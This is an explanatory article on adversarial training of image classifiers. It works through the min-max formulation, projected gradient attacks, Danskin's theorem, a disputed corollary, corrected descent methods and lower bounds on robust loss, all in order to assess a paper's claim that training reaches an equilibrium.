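# Equilibrium in adversarial training: when a robust classifier stops improving by updating its parameters

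## Adversarial training and the claim that it settles

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. The trainer fits the classifier to inputs altered to cause as much error as possible, and recomputes those alterations as the classifier changes. The method addresses a weakness that researchers demonstrated in 2013 and 2014: an image classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary photographs will often mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice.

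In adversarial training, the attacks change whenever the classifier does, so training might never settle. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues claim in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* that it does. They say training ends at a point where any further change to the classifier would fix some weaknesses and open others, and that this limits what an attacker can achieve.

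### Parameters, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible class. The probabilities add up to 1. The classifier is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters, written collectively as θ. Training means choosing the values of these parameters, and a modern neural network has millions of them.

To choose well, the trainer needs a score for how bad a prediction is. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the classifier outputs 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. The loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the classifier had given cat only 0.1, the loss would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss is zero when the correct class gets a probability of 1, and it grows without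 limit as that probability approaches zero.

Ordinary training averages this loss over many labelled examples and then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the average rises or falls as each parameter changes. The trainer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average and repeats, often many thousands of times.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier makes a mistake or its loss rises. Without the limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can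 tell what the original showed.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the input. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The most common norm in this literature is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the input. Under this norm, an ε of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 (also written 8/255) lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel up or down by as much as 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change others.

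Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, though people often forget to state the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of ε = 8. After ordinary training, their larger network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 3.5% under an attack that searched for the worst alteration in 20 steps. A copy trained on single-step attacks scored 95.1% against the single-step attack but 0.0% against the 20-step one. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

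### One round of training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner part, the maximum, is the highest loss the attacker can cause on this input without exceeding the budget. E averages this maximum over all labelled examples, which gives the worst-case loss. Solving the outer part means finding the parameters that make the worst-case loss as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

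Nobody has a formula that solves the inner part for a neural network, so the trainer searches, usually by projected gradient ascent. The search starts from a random point within the budget. At each step the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for every pixel whether brightening it would raise the loss or lower it, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now strayed further from its original value than ε allows, the trainer pulls it back to the limit. In symbols,

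xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with the budget of 8. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 levels, so the projection has real work to do.

The trainer then treats the altered inputs as ordinary training data. It computes the loss on them, takes the gradient with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters against the gradient. It then discards the altered inputs, because they were the worst the search could find for the old parameters and the next round needs new ones.

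The loop can be worked through by hand for a classifier with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that decides between classes A and B from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The parameters start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1. The only training example belongs to class A and has measurements (1, 0.2). Before any attack, the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. The attacker may move each measurement by at most 0.5.

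- **Attack.** Both parameters are positive, so the attacker does most harm by lowering both measurements as far as the budget allows, to (0.5, −0.3). The score falls to 0.47, the probability of class A to 0.62, and the loss rises to 0.49.
- **Update.** At this altered input the loss falls if w₁ goes up and w₂ goes down, since the second measurement is now negative. A gradient step of size 2 gives w₁ = 1.38 and w₂ = −0.13. On the altered input from the previous step the loss is now 0.39.
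- **Attack again.** The second parameter has changed sign, so lowering the second measurement no longer hurts. Raising it does. The attacker switches to (0.5, 0.7), where the loss is 0.44.

The update reduced the worst-case loss from 0.49 to 0.44. The gain looked larger before the attack changed direction in response, which erased almost half of the apparent improvement.

There is something slightly suspicious about the update step. It computes the slope of the loss with the altered input held still, although the attacker will move as soon as the parameters do. Why should that slope point the right way? Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and a single alteration is the worst one, then the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss at that alteration, and the trainer may ignore the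 attacker's next move for the purpose of a very small step. (The step in the hand-worked case was a large one, which is why the attacker's answer showed up so plainly.)

They acknowledge that real networks don't quite meet the conditions. A typical network's formula has kinks, and the search finds good attacks but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. As evidence that the search comes close, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They concede that a rare, much worse alteration could still exist, but the results suggest that an attacker using the same kind of search would struggle to find it.

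The procedure worked well enough to become the basis for most later defences. After adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under the 20-step attack. Years later, the best CIFAR-10 model in a comparison by Ledda and colleagues scored 93.27% on unaltered images and 71.07% under attack. The later figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that mostly uses an ensemble of several attacks, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The improvement is still large, although the later model misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

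### The claim and its four premises

Ledda and colleagues studied attacks on uncertainty estimates, not how adversarial training ends, in a 2024 preprint that *Pattern Recognition* published online in October 2025. Many systems accept a classifier's confident predictions and send uncertain ones to a person. An attacker can exploit this without changing any predicted label. Raising the uncertainty on every input overwhelms the reviewers, and Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose system starts requesting further analyses that patients don't need. Lowering the uncertainty lets doubtful inputs through without inspection. They wanted to know whether adversarial training, which was designed to prevent wrong labels, also protects against these attacks.

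The equilibrium claim is a step in their theoretical argument that the answer is yes. They write that training reaches an equilibrium in which the classifier "would not improve its robustness by updating its parameters", because an update might fix some vulnerabilities but would also expose the model to new ones. They conclude that, for each input and label, the equilibrium bounds the loss an attacker can cause by lowering the probability of a chosen class. They call this class the target, although much of the literature on attacks uses that word for the class the attacker wants the classifier to output.

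All this takes two sentences, and a lemma (an auxiliary result) follows directly, with a formula for the probabilities that a classifier would output at the equilibrium. The two sentences contain several assertions, any of which could be true while another is false:

1. **The attacks change with the parameters.** The alteration that does most harm at one parameter setting need not be the most harmful at the next. Ledda and colleagues state this outright: the altered inputs in each round depend on the parameters in that round, so the training data themselves shift as training goes on.
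2. **At some parameter setting, every repair opens another weakness.** This asserts that a certain kind of point exists. It covers every possible update, including ones that the training procedure would never try. The authors don't define a vulnerability, which could be a single input, a whole class, or one way of altering an input among several.
3. **Training arrives at that setting and stays there.** Existence alone would not give this. A pencil has a position in which it balances on its tip, and nobody finds pencils standing that way.
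4. **At that setting the attacker's effect on each class has a ceiling.** The authors introduce this with a "therefore", as something the equilibrium brings with it. They measure the effect by how far an attack moves the probability that the classifier gives to the class, which they call attack strength and write as β.

The first premise describes the procedure, the second and third together express what people ordinarily mean when they say that training settles, and the fourth is the one the authors use later. They use their lemma to derive a theorem that adversarial training leaves a classifier less confident than ordinary training would, then look for this underconfidence in 23 existing models.

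Ledda and colleagues add their own caveats. The analysis covers only two classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten. It also assumes that the model finds the equilibrium, so they don't claim to have shown the third premise. Earlier in the paper, they assume a data set so large that the classifier has nothing left to learn from more examples. The only remaining uncertainty is then the kind that more data can't remove, as when a handwritten character could equally be a 5 or an S. They ask readers to treat the theory as a "compass" for research, not an ultimate account, and accept that its assumptions may not match the complexity of real systems.

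## What it means that no parameter update helps

The second premise is that at some parameter setting no update helps, because any update that fixes one weakness creates another. Ledda and colleagues don't prove this, and no one can prove or refute it without first defining "robustness" and "vulnerability" precisely.

Worst-case loss is the obvious measure of robustness because adversarial training tries to lower it and it changes gradually with the parameters, whereas robust accuracy jumps whenever an input's classification changes from right to wrong. We can then define a vulnerability as one alteration of one input, and its severity as the loss it causes. Under these definitions, the premise that no parameter update helps is about how the largest of many losses changes with the parameters, which is the subject of a theorem in optimisation theory.

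### Danskin's theorem

For a single labelled input, the worst-case loss φ(θ) is the largest loss that any alteration within the budget can produce. The active attacks are the one or more alterations that attain this loss at the current parameters.

Now move the parameters a short distance t in a direction h. The slope of the worst-case loss in that direction is

φ′(θ; h) = limit of [φ(θ + t·h) − φ(θ)] / t, as t shrinks to zero from above

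Because t is positive, this slope describes only movement in the given direction. The slope in the opposite direction is a separate quantity.

Danskin's theorem, which Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, dates to 1966, gives the slope:

φ′(θ; h) = max over active attacks δ of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The expression after "max" is the rate at which the loss from one attack rises as the parameters move along h. To apply the theorem, we compute this rate for every active attack and keep the highest. The theorem requires the set of allowed alterations to be closed and bounded, which the budget ensures. The loss must also have a gradient with respect to the parameters for every alteration, and this gradient must vary continuously.

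An attack whose loss is clearly below the maximum stays below it if the step is short enough, so only the attacks tied for the maximum matter. Of these, the attacker will use the one that gains most from the step. When only one attack reaches the maximum, the theorem reduces to the special case that justifies the usual training step.

No update helps, to first order, when φ′(θ; h) is zero or positive in every direction h. Nobody can check every direction for a network with millions of parameters. Fortunately there is an equivalent condition. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss from active attack i. If the parameters are free to move in any direction, θ is a stationary point exactly when some weights satisfy

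Σ pᵢ gᵢ = 0, with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

In words, some weighted average of the active attacks' gradients is zero.

Suppose such weights exist. Then the weighted average of the rates h · gᵢ is also zero for any direction h. Numbers that average to zero can't all be negative, so the loss on at least one active attack doesn't fall, and by Danskin's theorem neither does the worst-case loss.

Suppose instead that no weighted average of the gradients is zero. The possible averages form a convex set, which has a point v closest to zero. Every gradient gᵢ satisfies v · gᵢ ≥ |v|², because otherwise moving from v towards gᵢ would lead closer to zero. Moving the parameters in the direction −v therefore lowers the loss from every active attack at once, at a rate of at least |v|². So a helpful update exists whenever the gradients don't cancel. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence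 Functions* (2020) also uses Danskin's theorem to derive a condition on every direction, because its analysis depends on how parameters behave at a minimum of the worst-case loss.

### Two attacks that pull in opposite directions

The smallest case has one parameter θ, between 0 and 1, and an attacker with two options. Suppose darkening the picture causes a loss of 2 − θ and brightening it causes a loss of 1 + 2θ.

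| θ | Loss from darkening | Loss from brightening | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 | 11/6 |
| 1/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Below θ = 1/3, darkening is the worse attack, and raising θ reduces its loss. Above 1/3, brightening is worse, and lowering θ reduces its loss. At 1/3 both attacks give a loss of 5/3, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss. The slope there is −1 for the darkening loss and +2 for the brightening loss, so weights of 2/3 on darkening and 1/3 on brightening give a combined slope of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0.

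These weights also have a meaning for the attacker. If the attacker darkens the picture two times in three and brightens it otherwise, choosing at random, the average loss is

2/3 × (2 − θ) + 1/3 × (1 + 2θ) = 5/3

and θ has dropped out. The trainer can do nothing to this average. Since the worse of two losses is never below their average, no θ can have a worst-case loss below 5/3, which proves that 1/3 is the best setting in the whole range. (In game theory, θ = 1/3 and this random mix form a Nash equilibrium.)

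A small step to the right reduces the loss from darkening and increases the loss from brightening. A small step to the left does the reverse. Either step raises the worst-case loss, so neither update helps.

Updates that weaken different attacks can easily conflict when a model has one parameter, which can only increase or decrease, but a network's parameters can change in many more directions. Two gradients cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions, and linearly independent gradients (none of them a combination of the others) can't cancel. If the gradients for the active attacks on an input are linearly independent, some update weakens all of those attacks together. So several strong attacks don't by themselves show that weakening one must strengthen another.

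Whether any update helps therefore depends partly on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss after training fell as they gave the network more capacity while keeping the attacker the same. When no update helps a smaller network, a larger one may still improve, since the added parameters can supply a direction of improvement that the smaller network didn't have.

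### Gradients that cancel between inputs

Updates can also stop helping when each input has a single worst attack, because training averages the worst-case loss over a whole data set. In that case, the gradient of the total worst-case loss is the sum of the gradients at those attacks, which is the formula in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). This sum can be zero even when none of the individual gradients is zero. An update that lowers the loss on some inputs then raises it on others by the same total amount, to first order.

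Whether a parameter update helps can have little to do with the attacker, as a classifier with a movable threshold θ shows. The classifier decides between classes A and B from one measurement x, and gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is x − θ. The two training inputs are x = 1 from class A and x = −1 from class B. The attacker may move each measurement by up to 0.5. For every θ, the most harmful attack lowers the class A input to 0.5 and raises the class B input to −0.5.

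At θ = 0, both inputs have a loss of 0.474. The slopes are about +0.38 for the class A input and −0.38 for the class B input, so they cancel. Raising θ to 0.1 reduces the class B loss to 0.437 but increases the class A loss to 0.513, so the average rises slightly to 0.475. No other threshold gives a lower average loss than θ = 0.

The attacks in this example never change, so the first of the four premises, that the worst attacks depend on the parameters, is false here. Yet every update that improves the result on one input worsens it on the other. Even with a budget of zero, which removes the attacker, θ = 0 is still the best threshold. Ordinary training routinely stops at balances like this.

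The premise can therefore be true simply because gradients cancel between inputs, which is not specific to adversarial training. The lemma that Ledda and colleagues go on to prove relies on this kind of balance. It weighs an input's appearances with label A against its appearances with label B and allows one attack for each label. It does not require two attacks on the same labelled input to be tied.

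In a real data set, both can happen together. The general condition holds when the active attacks on each input can be given weights that add up to 1 for that input, so that the resulting weighted gradients average to zero over the inputs.

### Stationary points, minima and Pareto optima

Stationarity is a weaker condition than no parameter update helping. If the worst-case loss near θ = 0 were 1 − θ², its slope at zero would be zero, so θ = 0 would be stationary, yet a small step in either direction would lower the loss. The first-order condition doesn't rule this out because it depends only on the slope, not the curvature.

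At a local minimum, no nearby parameter setting has a lower worst-case loss. Every local minimum away from the edges of the parameter range is stationary, but not every stationary point is a local minimum. A better setting may also exist further away, so if "any update" includes changes of any size, the parameters must be at a global minimum, which is the min-max solution. When every attack's loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards or runs straight, every stationary point is a global minimum. The losses in the two-attack example are convex, but those of neural networks generally aren't.

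Ledda and colleagues' explanation of why the classifier is stuck sounds more like Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. A parameter setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting lowers one of the losses without raising another. The worst-case loss can still improve from such a setting, as the two-attack example shows. Every θ between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal there, since any change helps against one attack and hurts against the other. At θ = 1 the worst-case loss is 3. Lowering θ to 1/3 increases the loss under the darkening attack, as they describe, but reduces the worst-case loss to 5/3, which makes the classifier more robust.

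The reason given in the premise, that some other loss rises, is therefore too weak. For a single input, at least one of the active attacks must stay as strong or get stronger. Over a data set, the harm to some inputs must be at least as large as the gain on the rest.

Conversely, a parameter setting that minimizes the worst-case loss need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose the example also includes a third attack, whose loss is always below 1 and can be reduced through a separate parameter. At θ = 1/3, the trainer can reduce this loss without raising the losses on the other two attacks, but the worst-case loss stays at 5/3. If only one setting minimizes the worst-case loss, however, that setting is always Pareto optimal.

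A classifier can also reach a point where no update helps even though there is no tradeoff between attacks. For example, part of a network may output zero for every input within the budget, so small changes to that part's parameters make no difference. If all the gradients vanish for reasons like this, the stationarity condition holds with a single active attack and a weight of 1. The classifier is then stuck because no small update fixes any weakness, rather than because each fix opens a new one.

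For both the claim and its stated reason to hold, the parameters must be at least at a local minimum of the worst-case loss, and nonzero gradients from different attacks, different inputs, or both must cancel there. Gradient-based training uses only slopes, so it can at best detect that a point is stationary, not whether it is a minimum.

Such a minimum may not exist. Suppose the threshold classifier has a second parameter w that multiplies its score, and θ stays at zero. With a budget of 0.5, the worst-case loss on each input is ln(1 + e^(−w/2)). This loss is 0.474 at w = 1 and 0.007 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w increases, so there is no equilibrium.

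If the budget rises to 1.2, the situation reverses. The attacker can now move each measurement across to the other class's side, and the worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0, where it is ln 2, or about 0.69. There the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half for every input, so all alterations of an input produce the same loss. If w becomes positive, the attacker moves the measurement across zero, and if w becomes negative, the attacker moves it away from zero. No update helps and the attacker can't change the output, but the classifier is useless. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against a strong attacker, the networks ended up always predicting the same class, although they could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training.

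### The disputed corollary

The training procedure uses one worst attack per input, while Danskin's theorem uses all the active ones. Mądry and colleagues tried to justify using only one with a corollary in an appendix. According to the corollary, if the loss has a non-zero gradient at a worst attack, moving the parameters against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

The corollary is false because two active attacks on one input can balance each other. In the two-attack example, the gradients at θ = 1/3 are −1 and +2, yet the worst-case loss is already at its minimum. If the corollary were true, any non-zero active gradient would provide a way to improve, and training could stop only where all the active gradients were zero.

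Each update moves θ by the learning rate η times the gradient, in the opposite direction. If the attack search returns the darkening attack, whose gradient is −1, the trainer raises θ by η. The worst-case loss then rises from 5/3 to 5/3 + 2η, because brightening is now the stronger attack. If the search returns the brightening attack, whose gradient is 2, the trainer lowers θ by 2η, and the worst-case loss rises by the same amount because darkening is now stronger. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't prevent it.

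*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample and points out that the harm doesn't depend on the learning rate. Cevher, a coauthor, teaches a shorter one. Suppose the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this worst case. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it takes θ below zero, where |θ| is larger.

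The proof by Mądry and colleagues wrongly infers that the worst-case loss falls in one direction because it rises in the opposite one. They apply Danskin's theorem along the gradient of the chosen attack. In that direction, the worst-case loss rises at the highest rate among the active attacks, which is at least the chosen attack's own rate, the squared length of its gradient. They conclude that the worst-case loss falls when the parameters move the other way. This would follow for a smooth function, whose forward and backward slopes differ only in sign, but it can fail at a corner such as the one in |θ|, where the function rises both ways. Moving downhill for one attack lowers the worst-case loss only if the direction is downhill for all the active attacks.

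The corollary holds when a single attack is active, but exact ties between attacks can matter even when they are rare. A defender of the corollary could argue otherwise, much as Mądry and colleagues do about the kinks in a network's formula, which they expect training never to hit. The two-attack example has only one tie in the whole range, but the minimum is at that tie and good updates lead towards it. At θ = 0.3, darkening is the only active attack and the corollary correctly implies that raising θ helps, but any step longer than 0.05 overshoots and increases the worst-case loss. The closer the trainer gets to the tie, the shorter the step has to be.

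Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found attacks from different starting points that had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees. In the slides for a talk at Warwick, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents the same pattern as evidence that the optimised attacks are typically not unique. The measurements don't establish exact ties, because the losses were only similar. But a training step has a finite length, so a near-tie can cause the same problem as an exact tie.

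Mądry and colleagues' more modest argument still holds. A small enough step against the gradient at one attack reduces the loss from that attack. However, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the update may leave the model less robust to other adversarial examples made from the same input. The premise of Ledda and colleagues is very close to this, but it covers all updates rather than one kind.

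### A corrected update and how it performed

At θ = 1/3 no direction was any good, so the corollary's failure cost nothing except the step. A single attack's gradient can also point the wrong way when a good direction exists. Add a parameter μ, between −1/2 and 1/2, that raises both losses equally, so that darkening causes a loss of 2 − θ + μ and brightening causes 1 + 2θ + μ. Start at θ = 1/3 and μ = 0, where both losses are 1.667. The gradients, with the θ part first, are (−1, 1) for darkening and (2, 1) for brightening. With a learning rate of 0.1:

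- The gradient at the darkening attack leads to θ = 0.433 and μ = −0.1. Darkening now causes a loss of only 1.467, but brightening causes 1.767.
- The gradient at the brightening attack leads to θ = 0.133 and μ = −0.1. Brightening drops to 1.167, and darkening rises to 1.767.
- Averaging the gradients with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives (0, 1). A step against this average leaves θ alone, takes μ to −0.1 and reduces both losses to 1.567.

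The average in the last step is v from the derivation of the stationarity condition, the weighted average closest to zero. Since v isn't zero here, some update helps against both attacks, but following either attack's gradient alone doesn't produce that update.

Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this reading of the theorem. It computes many worst attacks instead of one and uses them together to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) calls it the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. However, the guarantee depends on which attacks the search finds. If the search misses an active attack, the update may strengthen it.

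On CIFAR-10, networks trained with DDi gained robustness faster early in training than networks trained with one attack per input, and their training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues ran these experiments on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, to stay within the theorem's conditions. An activation is the function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, is not smooth because it replaces negative numbers with zero, which creates a kink. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over a group of inputs.

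Latorre and colleagues say in their abstract that single-attack training still performs better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain this. Cevher says in his lecture that, in practice, the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". In his Warwick slides, he includes an experiment that restores batch normalisation, ReLU and momentum (which carries part of the previous update into the next one), and suggests, with a joke about "Graduate Student Descent", that hand-tuning might improve DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* accepts Latorre and colleagues' correction and adapts DDi to language tasks.

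For convex losses, subgradients at least partly explain why the wrong direction does so little harm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for convex losses, in which the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A subgradient is the slope of a line (or, with more parameters, a flat surface) that touches the worst-case loss at the current point and never rises above it. A short step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but it brings the parameters closer to the minimum. In the example with θ and μ, the minimum is at θ = 1/3 and μ = −1/2, a distance of 0.5 from the start. The step based on darkening alone increased the worst-case loss from 1.667 to 1.767 but cut that distance to 0.41. With steps that shrink at a suitable rate, single-attack training reaches the minimum of a convex problem, even if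 the worst-case loss rises many times along the way. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the success of single-attack training there needs another explanation.

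## When the data themselves make classes compete

With its second parameter, the threshold classifier could bring its worst-case loss close to zero at a budget of 0.5, but not at a budget of 1.2. A network with a billion parameters would have done no better at the larger budget.

The classes compete when the attacker can make their inputs identical. With inputs x = 1 from class A and x = −1 from class B, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move the first anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5, and these ranges don't touch. A budget of 1.2 lets the attacker move both inputs to zero. The classifier can't distinguish them there, so raising the probability it gives to A lowers the probability it gives to B.

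### What happens at a shared point

The neighbourhood of an input is the set of points to which the attacker can move it within the budget. Write q for the lowest probability to which the attacker can push the input's true label, so that the worst-case loss on the input is −ln q. Suppose the neighbourhoods of an A input and a B input share a point. Then q for the A input is at most the probability of A at that point, and q for the B input is at most the probability of B there. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, so

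q_A + q_B ≤ 1

This holds for every classifier, whatever its size or training. Under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, two neighbourhoods overlap exactly when the inputs are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move both to their midpoint.

If an input's neighbourhood doesn't overlap with the neighbourhood of any input from another class, a flexible enough classifier can give the true label a probability of 1 throughout that neighbourhood. Altering the input within it then doesn't change the output. If no neighbourhoods from different classes overlap, the lowest possible worst-case loss is zero, and correcting the classifier on one input doesn't have to make it worse on another.

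### Two small conflicts

When one A and one B have overlapping neighbourhoods and each makes up half of the data, the classifier does best with q_B = 1 − q_A, which gives an average loss of −½ ln[q_A(1 − q_A)]. The product is largest at q_A = 1/2, where it is 1/4, so no classifier can get the average loss below ln 2, about 0.693. The attacker can force at least this loss by always moving both inputs to the shared point, where the two classes are equally likely.

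The next example has one A at x = 0 and two Bs at x = −2 and x = 2, all of equal weight, and the budget is still 1.2. The adversary can move the A and the left B to −1, or the A and the right B to 1, but it can't move all three to the same point. If the classifier guarantees the A a probability a of being classified correctly, it can guarantee each B at most 1 − a.

| Probability guaranteed to A | Loss on A | Loss on each B | Average loss |
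|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.654 |
| 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.637 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The average loss is lowest when A gets probability 1/3 and each B gets 2/3. Raising A's probability from there to 0.4 lowers the loss on A by 0.182 and raises the loss on each B by 0.105, or 0.211 for the two together. Raising it at only one meeting point would leave the loss on one B unchanged, but it wouldn't lower the loss on A, because the attacker would move A to the other point. Ledda and colleagues describe this pattern, in which repairing one weakness opens others, and no classifier can avoid it here.

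The attacker's best play is to send each B to its meeting point and the A to either meeting point with probability 1/2. Each point then receives half of the A's weight and all of one B's, so A is the right answer there one time in three. Against this no classifier can do better than to answer 1/3, for an average loss of 0.637. The random choice matters. If the attacker always sent the A to x = 1, a classifier that knew this could give each class one half at that point and give B a probability of 1 at x = −1, and the average loss would be only 0.462. (The two halves are also the mixing weights that make the gradients of the A's two active attacks cancel against those of the Bs.)

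### The conflict graph

The conflict graph of a data set has a dot for every input and a line between any two inputs of different classes whose neighbourhoods overlap. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this idea to find the fewest errors that any two-class classifier can make under attack. A classifier that commits to one label at each point can get at most one of two conflicting inputs right. So if we pair off as many conflicting inputs as possible, using each input at most once, the number of pairs is a lower bound on the number of errors. They prove that some classifier makes exactly that many errors. The A and its two Bs form only one pair, so the lower bound is one error on the three inputs.

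Training usually minimises cross-entropy, though, and counting errors doesn't settle how low that can go. The classifier with the fewest errors in the three-input example could give A no probability at all, which would make the cross-entropy infinite. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, found the lowest cross-entropy by solving

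minimise Σ −pᵥ ln qᵥ, with 0 ≤ qᵥ ≤ 1 for every input v, and qᵤ + qᵥ ≤ 1 for every line between u and v

where pᵥ is the weight of input v in the data. The problem is convex. Its variables are the guaranteed probabilities, and no network appears anywhere. The answer still describes a real classifier, because any set of values that obeys the constraints is attainable. At each point, the classifier gives A the highest q of any A input that the attacker could have moved there, and gives B the rest.

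The solution divides the inputs into groups. Within a group, every A gets a probability equal to class A's share of the group's weight, and every B gets class B's share. In the three-input example there is one group, with shares of 1/3 and 2/3. An input with no conflicts forms its own group and gets a probability of 1. Bhagoji and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the data in one group, then either proves this grouping correct or splits the group in two and repeats the process on each part. On their data it ran up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver. The solution also gives a strategy for the attacker, which is the share of altered inputs that should land at each meeting point.

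With more than two classes, knowing which pairs overlap is no longer enough. Suppose three inputs of equal weight, each from a different class, overlap in pairs but have no point common to all three. A classifier can guarantee each a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of ln 2. If all three neighbourhoods do share a point, the three probabilities there add up to 1, each input gets 1/3, and the loss rises to ln 3, about 1.099. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore add a constraint for every group of inputs from different classes that share a point. They measure loss as 1 minus the probability of the true class, which gives 1/2 and 2/3 in these two cases. (The formulas printed for this example give 1 minus the loss, although the paper labels them as the loss.)

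The larger groups made little difference at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues counted 3 million overlapping triples and 10 million overlapping quadruples, but adding the constraints from these groups didn't change the lower bound.

All these results give a minimum loss that the attacker can force on every classifier. Ledda and colleagues instead claim a limit on how much the attacker can change a class's probability (their β) once training has settled.

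### Lower bounds on real images

In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues took two classes at a time, with 5,000 training images from each. For classes 3 and 7, the lowest possible cross-entropy stayed at zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 3.0 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Below those budgets, some classifier classifies every training image correctly under any attack. For comparison, a change of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

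Classes conflict even less under the ℓ∞ norm. The 2019 paper, with 2,000 images per class, found a lower bound of zero for almost every budget. On CIFAR-10, the bound rose above zero only at budgets above 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual 8/255. At a budget of 0.5, every pair of images conflicts because the attacker can turn both into the same uniform grey.

Trained networks do worse than the lower bounds, and the gap varies a lot with the data. The table compares the two under ℓ2 budgets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows are for models with a proof of robustness.

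| Data and measure | Budget | Lowest possible | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes, cross-entropy | 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes, cross-entropy | 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 |
| MNIST, ten classes, share of errors | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, ten classes, share of errors | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes, share of errors | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes, share of errors | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

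The Fashion-MNIST figures come from Bhagoji and colleagues, and the others come from Dai and colleagues, who used the best provably robust models from a leaderboard. Those models look somewhat worse than they are, because an input counts as an error unless a proof shows that no attack on it can succeed.

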